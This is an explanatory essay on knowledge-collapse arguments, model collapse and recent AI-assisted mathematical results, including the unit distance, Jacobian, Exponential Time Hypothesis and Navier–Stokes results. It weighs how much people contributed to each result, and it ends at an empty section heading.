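# Can AI systems extend the knowledge frontier on their own?

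## What knowledge-collapse arguments claim and what they assume about AI

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly from text that people wrote. Many people now ask them for explanations and advice they would once have worked out themselves or looked up in a book or on a website. Since 2024, several researchers have argued that this habit could shrink the knowledge a society shares, and that the loss, usually called knowledge collapse, could last.

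The danger of knowledge collapse depends partly on what AI can add to shared knowledge. If AI systems only reuse what people already know, and people learn less because AI answers their questions, then nothing replaces old knowledge as it goes out of date or out of use. If AI systems can discover new things on their own, shared knowledge has a second source, and the arguments for collapse need at least some revision.

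### How reliance on AI could shrink common knowledge

The term "knowledge collapse" comes from *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024), which defines it as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they believe is available and worth having. The second part matters because a document in an archive is of no use if everyone thinks it isn't worth going to read.

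Peterson starts from the tendency of language models to give central, common answers. In one of the paper's examples, cited by the technology news site The Decoder, a user asks what causes inflation and the model answers "monetary policy". The answer leaves out the views of other schools of economics, though it is not false. Peterson also asked two small language models for lists of languages. A sign language came up once and Italian 508 times, although by Peterson's figures slightly more people use sign languages than speak Italian.

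Human writers can also spread the narrowing. *RAG Collapse* (2026), a study of AI systems that look up documents before answering, gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them without AI help. AI-text detectors would not flag the article, even though its substance comes from ChatGPT's answer.

To see when this leads to collapse, Peterson simulated 25 people who repeatedly choose how to learn. They can draw a piece of knowledge from the whole range, or draw one at a discount from an AI system whose range leaves out the rare ends. Everything they learn goes into a shared picture of the world. In the default version, a 20% discount left that picture 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount did. Some discount is plausible, because *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) describes AI search summaries and chatbots as increasingly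 easier to reach than alternatives such as libraries.

Two results from the same simulation give reason to doubt the collapse argument. First, people who quickly notice that neglected knowledge has become valuable go back for it, which offsets much of the damage. Second, the narrowing keeps getting worse only if each new generation mistakes the reduced range of knowledge for all there is. Otherwise, the least common knowledge becomes rarer for a while, and then the range stops narrowing.

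*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion through a different mechanism. In its model, the problem arises when AI answers are good, and does not require them to be narrow or poor.

The model distinguishes general knowledge, which is useful to a whole community (how a disease works), from context-specific knowledge, which concerns one person or case (this patient's symptoms). A good decision needs both, and people usually acquire both through the same effort. For example, a software engineer who tracks down a rare fault repairs the company's own system and also learns something that would help other engineers. The engineer does the work for the sake of the repair, and the benefit to everyone else is a by-product that nobody pays for.

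If an AI system supplies the repair directly, the engineer has less reason to make the effort, and the by-product is lost too. Acemoglu and colleagues cite falling activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow as an early sign. General knowledge needs constant renewal because new diseases and new financial products make some of it obsolete. So if AI advice is accurate enough, and people cut their learning sharply when its reward falls (a high "effort elasticity"), general knowledge in the model eventually falls to zero. Everyone still receives precise personal advice, but it is worthless because the model assumes that facts about a single case have no value to someone who lacks the general knowledge to interpret them.

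### Model collapse

Model collapse happens in AI models rather than in people. A model trained repeatedly on the output of AI models loses rare content and then quality. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, using a small language model from Meta. They trained the model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a text of the same size, trained the next version on that, and repeated the cycle. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first version continued with muddled remarks on architecture, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

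Much of the damage occurs because each model learns from a finite sample of its predecessor's output, which tends to lose rare content first. A fact that appears once in a million sentences will probably be missing from a sample of a hundred thousand, and later models in the chain then have no way to recover it. When the team kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, performance fell only slightly.

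That last result is disputed. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of them conflicting. Two teams had even disagreed about whether the same experiment showed collapse, after an error measure for generated images doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that many prominent papers assume developers discard all real data after each round, which they consider unrealistic. But they accepted that the loss of rare content is a real threat. This matters most for knowledge collapse because Peterson's argument concerns rare knowledge and does not require AI models to end up producing gibberish.

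Even so, a society can keep learning when a model fails, because people can notice that an answer is poor and look elsewhere. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) links model collapse to Rogers' paradox, a result from the study of social learning. The paradox is that copying takes less effort than finding things out, yet a population that takes up copying can end up no better off, because copiers discover nothing themselves. The paper describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people could also copy from an AI system that tracked the population's average belief. The paradox still held, but it disappeared when people could learn for themselves after copying had failed them.

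### What each argument assumes about AI

In Peterson's simulation, AI can supply only part of what people could learn without it. Peterson grants at the start of the paper that AI may "generate new insights", but the simulation does not model them. It also assumes that the public cannot evaluate each claim and so absorbs good and bad claims alike.

The experiments on model collapse also assume that models train on unchecked AI output. Shumailov and colleagues warn against "indiscriminate" use of this output, and they did not filter out false sentences before training the next model. Their result therefore doesn't show what happens when developers keep only the output that has passed a test.

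Acemoglu and colleagues state their assumption about AI most explicitly. In their main model, AI gives personal advice and adds nothing to general knowledge. Their medical example is an AI that "does not invent new treatments or discover new diseases". They defend this simplification for fields where checking an answer is slow or costly, because AI there tends to draw on its own earlier output. In an extension of the same paper, they relax it and accept that AI "can create real novelty" where a machine can check the answer, as in board games, formal proof and the search for faster algorithms.

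In the extension, AI supplies a steady inflow of general knowledge, so the stock of general knowledge can fall to a low level but can no longer vanish. More accurate personal advice still discourages human learning, which leaves the stock smaller than it would be with less accurate advice. Acemoglu and colleagues draw this conclusion on the condition that AI-made knowledge cannot fully replace human knowledge.

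Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call the absence of any AI contribution the model's "most consequential assumption" and offer AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample. Their criticism is fair to the main model, but they overlook the later extension, which includes an AI contribution. They also argue that policy and design should be able to raise AI's contribution. This criticism still applies to the extension, where the contribution is a fixed quantity set outside the model and doesn't depend on the abilities of the AI giving the advice.

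The assumption that AI adds nothing to knowledge is common in this literature but not universal. The economists who make it most openly also describe where they expect it to fail.

### Two meanings of "AI only recombines"

People who doubt that AI can discover anything often argue that it only recombines its training data. This can mean two different things.

In a weak sense, recombination is building a new result out of known parts, which human researchers do constantly. In 1986, for example, the information scientist Don Swanson connected papers on fish oil and blood thickness with papers on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder that affects the fingers. No publication had directly linked fish oil to the syndrome. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) cites the case as evidence that new hypotheses can lie unnoticed in the published literature because no one can read all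 of it. An AI system that recombines in this sense can add to what a society knows.

In a strong sense, recombination means producing only rearrangements of existing knowledge that tell experts nothing new. The collapse arguments assume that AI is limited to something close to this. Ada Lovelace raised a similar objection in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, writing that it had no pretensions to "originate anything". The strong claim about AI can be tested, because specialists can judge whether a result taught them something. One clear counterexample would refute it, but would be little evidence of how much AI adds.

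### Agents, verifiers and Lean

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and acting on what it finds. It may split a goal into smaller tasks, search the literature, write and run a program, spot an error in the output and change the plan. Acemoglu and colleagues use "agentic AI" more narrowly, for systems that give advice fitted to one person's situation. Their warning is about this advice, so it does not automatically apply to agents that do research.

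A verifier is anything that checks whether a system's answer is right. The final score does this in a board game, and a laboratory test can do it in biology. With a verifier, an agent can make thousands of attempts and keep the few that pass, however unusual they are. This avoids the pattern behind model collapse, in which the next model trains on unchecked output. But verifiers vary widely in quality. A laboratory test takes time and materials, and a wrong hypothesis can sometimes pass it.

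Mathematics has the strictest checks. Lean is a programming language and proof checker. A mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof as code, and Lean checks every step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. Readers do not have to trust whoever wrote the proof, but they still have to confirm that the coded theorem matches the question they had in mind. Lean also cannot show that a theorem is new or that anyone will learn much from its proof.

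### Questions for a claimed discovery

A case counts against the assumption that AI adds nothing only if it stands up to four questions:

- Is the result correct? Fluent writing is no guide, and AI systems can produce invalid reasoning and invented references.
- Is it new? Someone may have priority, meaning that they reached the result first, perhaps in a paper that the AI's users had not read.
- What did people contribute?
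- Can others understand and use it? General knowledge is knowledge that a community can draw on, so a correct result that nobody can follow or apply adds less to it.

Autonomy here means the share of the work done without people, who rarely do all or none of it. The work has four stages: choosing the problem, finding the idea, testing it, and independently checking the finished result. King instead uses a scale from level 0, where AI is an ordinary tool, to level 5, where a system identifies important problems and pursues them with no human intervention in the discovery. King adds that the levels don't measure merit, since a level 5 system could produce trivial or incorrect work. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) divides research into six stages, from reviewing the literature to generating a finished paper. Two of the six concern writing and none is specifically for independent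 checking, where many disputes over AI discoveries begin.

An early robot called Adam shows how the answers can differ within a single project. King, Rowland and colleagues used it to study baker's yeast (*The Automation of Science*, 2009). Biologists believed that yeast made certain enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) but didn't know which genes encoded them. Adam's software looked up genes for the same enzymes in other organisms, searched the yeast genome for similar sequences, and treated each match as a hypothesis (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, 2010). It then worked out which nutrients ought to affect the growth of yeast lacking that gene. Robotic equipment grew the yeast and measured the result, and the software analysed the data.

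Adam generated and tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Its experiments supported 12 that had no earlier evidence. For six others, a literature search found that biologists had already published strong evidence. Adam's software had treated these problems as open because its database was incomplete. Although these six were not new, they suggested that the method worked.

At least one of Adam's conclusions was probably wrong. The experiments appeared to confirm that a gene encoded the enzyme glutaminase. But the gene was already known to help regulate metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern, and Adam's model of yeast did not cover that kind of regulation. The growth test could not distinguish between the two explanations, and Sparkes and colleagues left open the possibility that the gene has both functions.

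The researchers therefore checked three of Adam's conclusions by hand, purifying the proteins and measuring what they did, and confirmed all three. One of the three was among the six already in the literature, so ten of the 12 new findings are supported only by growth measurements.

Before Adam started, people chose the problem, wrote the software and built a logical model of yeast metabolism covering about 1,200 genes. They also programmed Adam with many separate facts, such as which enzyme a given gene encodes, according to an account in Scientific American. The University of Cambridge says that Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir helped to build the model and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions. King and colleagues reported that cycles of simple experiments then needed no human thought, although they advised keeping a technician nearby. Of the four stages,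 people chose the problem and did the independent checking, while Adam found the ideas, using a procedure people had written, and tested them.

King and colleagues addressed Lovelace's objection, conceding that Adam's knowledge was "of a modest kind" but denying that it was trivial. They pointed to an enzyme whose genes had puzzled biologists for 50 years. Adam's method was recombination in the weak sense. It combined known gene sequences with a known model of metabolism and made links that specialists had not.

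The team published a formal record, which others could also use, linking 6.6 million measurements to the hypotheses they bear on. The team then reused the data for a different purpose and found that most of the yeast strains with a missing gene grew slightly faster than normal yeast. This cast doubt on a common assumption that evolution had already tuned normal yeast for the fastest possible growth.

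## Three mathematical conjectures that AI showed to be false

In May, July and October 2026, AI systems disproved three well-known conjectures, statements that mathematicians had neither proved nor disproved. These results are more important than Adam's modest discoveries and easier to check, because a growth test can support a wrong hypothesis. The oldest conjecture dated from 1939, and hundreds of results in computer science depended on the newest, from 1999.

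A single exception is enough to disprove a general claim, so the AI systems could disprove each conjecture by finding something it ruled out, without building a theory. They found a better arrangement of points, a formula with an unexpected property, and a faster algorithm.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* illustrates the question with nine dots. Placed in a row, each an inch from the next, the dots form eight pairs exactly an inch apart. In a 3-by-3 grid with the same spacing, they form 12 such pairs, six across and six down.

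A large square grid gives about 2n pairs, but Erdős found a way to get more from it. Two grid points that are a steps apart in one direction and b in the other lie at a distance of √(a² + b²). Some whole numbers are the sum of two squares in more than one way, such as 65, which is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². A point well inside the grid therefore has 16 other points at distance √65, compared with four at distance 1. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes one unit gives about 8n pairs.

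Larger numbers with more suitable prime factors give even more pairs. Erdős matched the number to the size of the grid and reached n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. Because log log n keeps growing, though very slowly, the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, meaning that the maximum would be n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. The best proven upper limit was a constant times n^(4/3), which Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter established in 1984. The true maximum could lie anywhere between the two, and most experts agreed with Erdős.

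On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture (OpenAI, 2026). For infinitely many values of n, the model's proof gives an arrangement of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, where δ is a fixed positive number. The advantage over the grid therefore does not shrink as n grows.

The construction generalises Erdős's grid. Mathematicians can treat the grid as the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The construction uses a richer number system, in which each number has more than two coordinates. The whole numbers of this system form a regular lattice in a space with many dimensions, and the construction projects that lattice onto the plane.

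The model's proof used systems in which many steps between lattice points have length exactly 1 after the projection. Among the lattice points inside a box, every such step between two of them gives a unit distance. As the number of dimensions, f, increases, the number of points grows roughly like A^f and the number of available steps like B^f, for fixed A and B. The share of steps that stay inside the box shrinks exponentially as f grows. If B is large enough to outweigh this loss, the average number of unit distances per point is still a fixed power of the number of points, which produces the δ.

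The hard part is finding number systems with ever more dimensions in which B stays large enough. To find them, the model used infinite class field towers, which are endless sequences of number systems. Their existence follows from a theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich published in 1964.

OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to examine the proof. Nine of them published a shorter version with their comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They traced the main ingredients to earlier work in algebraic number theory, including a counting argument by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. Other researchers had already used the same towers in coding theory and to study how tightly spheres can pack. The new step was to let the number of dimensions grow without limit in a problem about the flat plane.

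Will Sawin, one of the nine, explained why people might have missed this step. The natural way to generalise the grid is to choose one richer number system and take more and more of its points. Every such system gives exactly Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that the choice matters. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of increasing the number of dimensions, but he called that "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

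The nine differed on how much the result shows about AI. Arul Shankar thought it showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the same group of experts would have found a counterexample in the time they spent studying the AI's, but that nobody had a reason to assemble them. Timothy Gowers proposed measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For the AI's proof, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, which is short but surprising, and the others seemed fairly generic. He guessed that the solution to a related Erdős problem, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz largely settled in 2011, would have needed many more hints. Even so, he would have recommended the AI's paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation".

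Thomas Bloom asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory has more to offer geometry than specialists had suspected, but it supplied no new geometric tools. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI similarly told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The result is therefore recombination in the weak sense, but it is also evidence against the strong claim that AI can tell experts nothing new.

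People chose the problem, but not specifically for this model. OpenAI was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems. Bloom had spent years collecting and clarifying such problems on a public website, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that AI companies came to use the site as a benchmark.

The computer scientist William Gasarch discussed how much humans contributed to the result in a blog post, *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026). One reader pointed out that OpenAI's paper includes the prompt, which was written by an AI system and calls for either a proof or a disproof of the conjecture. Another suspected that OpenAI's staff had adjusted the system over many failed attempts. Gary Marcus, a critic of AI companies, called the result AI-assisted. Gasarch preferred "AI-generated", mainly because he trusted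 the nine mathematicians.

Those mathematicians reported that the model produced the mathematics in one go and that people then improved the writing with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Scientific American, outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning, not the original output. They can therefore vouch for the proof more firmly than for how the model found it.

A later experiment makes OpenAI's account more plausible. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on the problem for 15 rounds without internet access and arrived at the same central design as OpenAI's model. However, the researchers already knew that the problem was worth the effort, which the first team had not known.

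Two OpenAI researchers, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, checked the proof first and then asked for outside help. Daniel Litt, who knew the theory of class field towers, was soon convinced. The nine also simplified the argument. The model's proof controlled many prime numbers at once, and Sawin noticed that one was enough. Their paper gives a complete proof in a few pages, for readers with graduate training in number theory.

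That version yields a δ of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Within days, Sawin sharpened each step and raised δ to 0.014114 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). The exponent is now known to lie between about 1.014 and 1.333. The attention also led Senger to publish *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026), which describes an attempt to lower the upper limit that he had been stuck on since 2021.

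Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom and three colleagues soon used related techniques on another Erdős conjecture. Under this conjecture, when all the sums and all the products of pairs of numbers from a set are collected, at least one of the two collections must be very large. The four found sets of real numbers for which both collections are smaller than conjectured. The version for whole numbers remains open.

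The model's paper did not properly credit closely related earlier ideas. Wood told Scientific American that this would be "professional malpractice" if a person who knew the earlier work had done it.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps. A map turns each point into another point, and a polynomial map does this using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one such map turns (x, y) into (x, y + x²), and subtracting x² from the second coordinate reverses it.

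The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or squeezes space near each point. Where it is zero, the map may flatten a small region and lose information. If it is never zero, the map is reversible near every point, but it could still send two distant points to the same place. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map can do this when its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. The conjecture was that it cannot, and that another polynomial map always reverses the first.

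On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample on the social network X. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* takes its title from the post. Alpöge had used Anthropic's model Fable 5. The map turns (x, y, z) into three new coordinates:

- f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
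- f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A reader can check it in two steps. The first is computing the determinant from nine derivatives, which measure how each output changes with each input. All the terms containing x, y or z cancel, so the determinant is −2 everywhere and the map meets the conjecture's condition.

The second step is to find two points that the map sends to the same place. Substituting x = y = 0 and z = −1/4 into the formulas shows that the map sends (0, 0, −1/4) to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2. The first output is then −13/16 + 9/16, or −1/4. The second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8, or 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, also 0. Since the map sends both points to (−1/4, 0, 0), no map can reverse it. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives a third point that the map sends there, (−1, 3/2, 13/2).

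The same paper explains how the counterexample extends to more dimensions: any further coordinates can simply stay unchanged. The two-dimensional conjecture is still open.

Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. A rough count supports this. Three polynomials in three variables with the example's degrees (7, 6 and 4) have 239 possible terms in total. Even if every coefficient were −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹¹⁴ maps to try, and the actual example has coefficients as large as 12. A search that assumed some structure could try far fewer maps, but someone would first have to guess the right structure.

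*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) describes a check of the map with Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean. Others published Lean checks on the same day. The paper also reports that Alpöge's announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map. So a person chose the problem, but this credit does not show how much mathematical guidance the prompt contained.

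It took a few more days to understand why the map works. Gao (2026) reports in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* that A. Gallagher published an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July, and that David Speyer gave a geometric explanation three days later, based on the tangent lines of a curve in the plane. Several of these tangents can pass through the same point. Each input describes a position on a tangent, so inputs on different tangents can give the same output.

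Gao extended this idea to every dimension above two. The resulting maps can send as many points as one likes to a typical destination. *An Explicit Characteristic-2 Counterexample to the Separable Jacobian Conjecture* (Huq-Kuruvilla, 2026) adapts the example to arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, where the original fails because its determinant, −2, becomes zero. In September, van den Essen, who had written a book on the subject in 2000, presented a simpler way to find a counterexample in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

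In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen objected that AI systems do not explain their answers. The three could explain which terms appear in the map but not their coefficients. Speyer's explanation answers much of this objection, although it came four days after the map. The new example relies on old geometry, and specialists could use both within a week.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

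The third conjecture concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (Xu, 2026), a report for the newspaper China Science Daily, describes the puzzle as a set of switches and a list of rules. Each rule lists three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its listed position. The task is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Many practical problems, from chip design to scheduling, can be written in this form.

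There are 2^n ways to set n switches. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, and a few hundred have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe. Methods faster than trying every setting have existed for decades. In August 2026 the best took about 1.307^n steps, according to a list of open problems, *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. The number of steps still grows exponentially, because each extra switch multiplies it by about 1.307.

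In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no method could avoid this pattern. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) gives the exact statement of their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is that for some constant c greater than zero, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps, even if that limit is multiplied by a factor that grows only as a power of the formula's length.

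An algorithm that takes 2^(o(n)) steps would refute this. Here o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. One such exponent is n/√(log₂ n), which equals n/4 for about 65,000 switches and n/10 for 2¹⁰⁰.

Two companies found such algorithms at almost the same time. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) dates the discovery of its core algorithm to 16 October in its provenance statement. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites OpenAI's preprint as dated 17 October and revised on 25 October. Both companies released their work on 26 October.

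Anthropic's algorithm counts all the settings that satisfy the rules, which is harder than determining whether one exists. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) outlines how it saves time. The algorithm works on a network of nodes connected by edges that carry bits (zeros and ones), and it solves large networks by repeating one method at several levels. Each level squares the number of nodes and reduces the exponent per bit on an edge by a constant factor.

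Repeated squaring reaches large sizes quickly (2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536), so a problem of size n can have only about log log n levels. The savings from these levels multiply to roughly √(log n), and the total running time is 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))), where O hides a constant factor. The saving grows without limit as n increases, which refutes the hypothesis.

OpenAI's algorithm also counts solutions, and it allows rules with any fixed number of switches. OpenAI checked its theorem in Lean, but Lean cannot check whether the code states the intended result. Szeider examined this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it does, though for a slightly slower running time that still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic also formalised its result in Lean.

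The companies describe different kinds of human involvement. Anthropic states that its AI model, Claude, found the core algorithm with "no human input", in 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output. Its researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The statement leaves out who chose the problem and how Claude received it. Hexagon, the website that hosts the paper, labels the text as mainly AI-generated, with "some parts" understood by humans.

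Xu's account of OpenAI's result focuses on how it was checked. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the effort to understand, verify and publish the proof. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, whose own hypothesis was at stake. OpenAI did not pay the experts or require them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo called the first version "completely unreadable", and the team prepared a clearer one before publication.

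*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published a proof that they called "elementary" in its title, which suggests that the result did not need a large new theory. Anthropic's 92 references also suggest that known tools were used in a new way, since they range from work on tensor networks, a way of organising large calculations, to the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. Even so, the team around OpenAI's proof plans a working group to write a version that people can read in full, an online review before the end of 2026 and a meeting in 2027.

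The algorithms have no practical use yet. Szeider calculated that the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables (switches) and clauses (rules). *Lowered crossover points* improved Anthropic's method, but estimated that no algorithm of this kind beats the older ones on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

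The theoretical consequences are much larger. Computer scientists often cannot prove outright that a problem is hard, so they prove that it is hard if ETH is true. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) says that hundreds if not thousands of results take this form. Their proofs are still valid, but they no longer show that the problems are hard.

Results that depend on SETH, a stronger version of the hypothesis, have the same problem. SETH held that as each rule involves more switches, the time needed by the best possible method gets closer to the time needed to try every setting. Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk had used SETH to argue that no algorithm can compute edit distance much faster than the standard method. Edit distance is the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one text into another. Their argument no longer rules out a much faster algorithm,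 though one may still be impossible.

Some other problems did become easier in theory. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several that researchers can translate efficiently into 3-SAT, including vertex cover, the problem of finding a small set of nodes that touches every link in a network. It also explains why other problems do not obviously benefit. If the chosen nodes must also form one connected piece, the natural translation needs about n log n variables, and the new algorithms save too little time to make up for the increase.

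Researchers have begun to rebuild the lost results on other assumptions. Brunner and colleagues propose using the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt introduced in 1990. They prove that it is equivalent to a weaker form of ETH, which rules out only running times of 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are slower than that, so they do not refute the weaker hypothesis. The usual method of proving that other problems are hard still works with it. *Lowered crossover points* observes that either company's result also refutes the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis, a consequence that neither AI-generated paper mentions.

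## Navier–Stokes, Yang–Mills and the Riemann hypothesis: who did the work

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each. Between September and November 2026, mathematicians and companies using AI settled two of them and half of a third. All three results passed a proof checker, so the main disagreements are about credit. In each case, people had done important work before the AI started, and in the last, a mathematician also guided the AI for months.

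### What OpenAI's agents proved about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous rather than as separate molecules. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed within a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup or singularity. A real fluid cannot do this, so the equations stop describing the fluid at a blowup. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, works against a blowup by evening out differences in speed.

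With the viscosity set to 1, the equations are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure, Δu is the effect of viscosity, and f is an outside force, such as the push of a stirring spoon. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. In the unforced problem f is zero, so any blow-up has to come from the fluid's own motion. In the forced problem a mathematician can choose f, as long as it is smooth, which rules out jumps, kinks and infinite values.

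The forced problem would be trivial if the force didn't have to be smooth. Anyone could write down a flow that blows up, put it into the equation and call whatever is left over the force. Normally that force would become infinite too. The challenge is to find a flow that blows up but whose huge terms cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published such a flow. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) gives the theorem that, for any viscosity above zero, some smooth force confined to a limited region drives a fluid from rest to unlimited speed by time 1, while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

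The flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches "like spaghetti", in the words of OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). If τ is the time left before the blowup, the vortex's width shrinks like τ^(1/2), its length shrinks like τ^(1/2 − h), and its speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h), where h is a positive constant. When the time left falls by a factor of 10,000, the vortex becomes 100 times narrower and more than 100 times faster. Its energy is roughly its speed squared times its volume, or τ^(1/2 − 3h). If h is less than 1/6, this energy shrinks towards zero, so the vortex can become infinitely fast without infinite energy.

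The official wording of the prize problem accepts a blowup with a smooth force, in variants C and D. However, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the forced version as less interesting than the unforced one and says mathematicians expected it to be much easier. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

### How much OpenAI's staff contributed

OpenAI says the project began on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. The researchers gave all the open Millennium problems to groups of AI agents running on an unreleased model. Some groups received the variants of the Navier–Stokes problem that require a proof of smoothness, and others received the variants that require a blowup. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

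The staff also set easier problems, including one on the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents found an unforced Euler blowup in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The staff also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

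The successful group had about 10,000 agents when it reached a proof, 88 hours after the first agents started. They had exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. Another model then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

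By this account, people chose the problems, allocated the computing power and controlled which ideas circulated, while the agents supplied the mathematics. That is more human involvement than writing a single prompt, but it is closer to managing research than to co-authoring it.

The proof was hard to read. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) used Claude and ChatGPT over several sessions to extract the main properties of OpenAI's flow from OpenAI's paper, then compared the results with that paper and the Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The Lean check therefore supports the theorem but does not verify each step of the written proof.

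Two mathematicians at Fudan University have since explained OpenAI's construction in two papers, then written their own self-contained version, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026). They simplified both main parts of the construction and credited OpenAI with two of the ideas they used. This is good evidence that specialists could learn something from the AI's proof.

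### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

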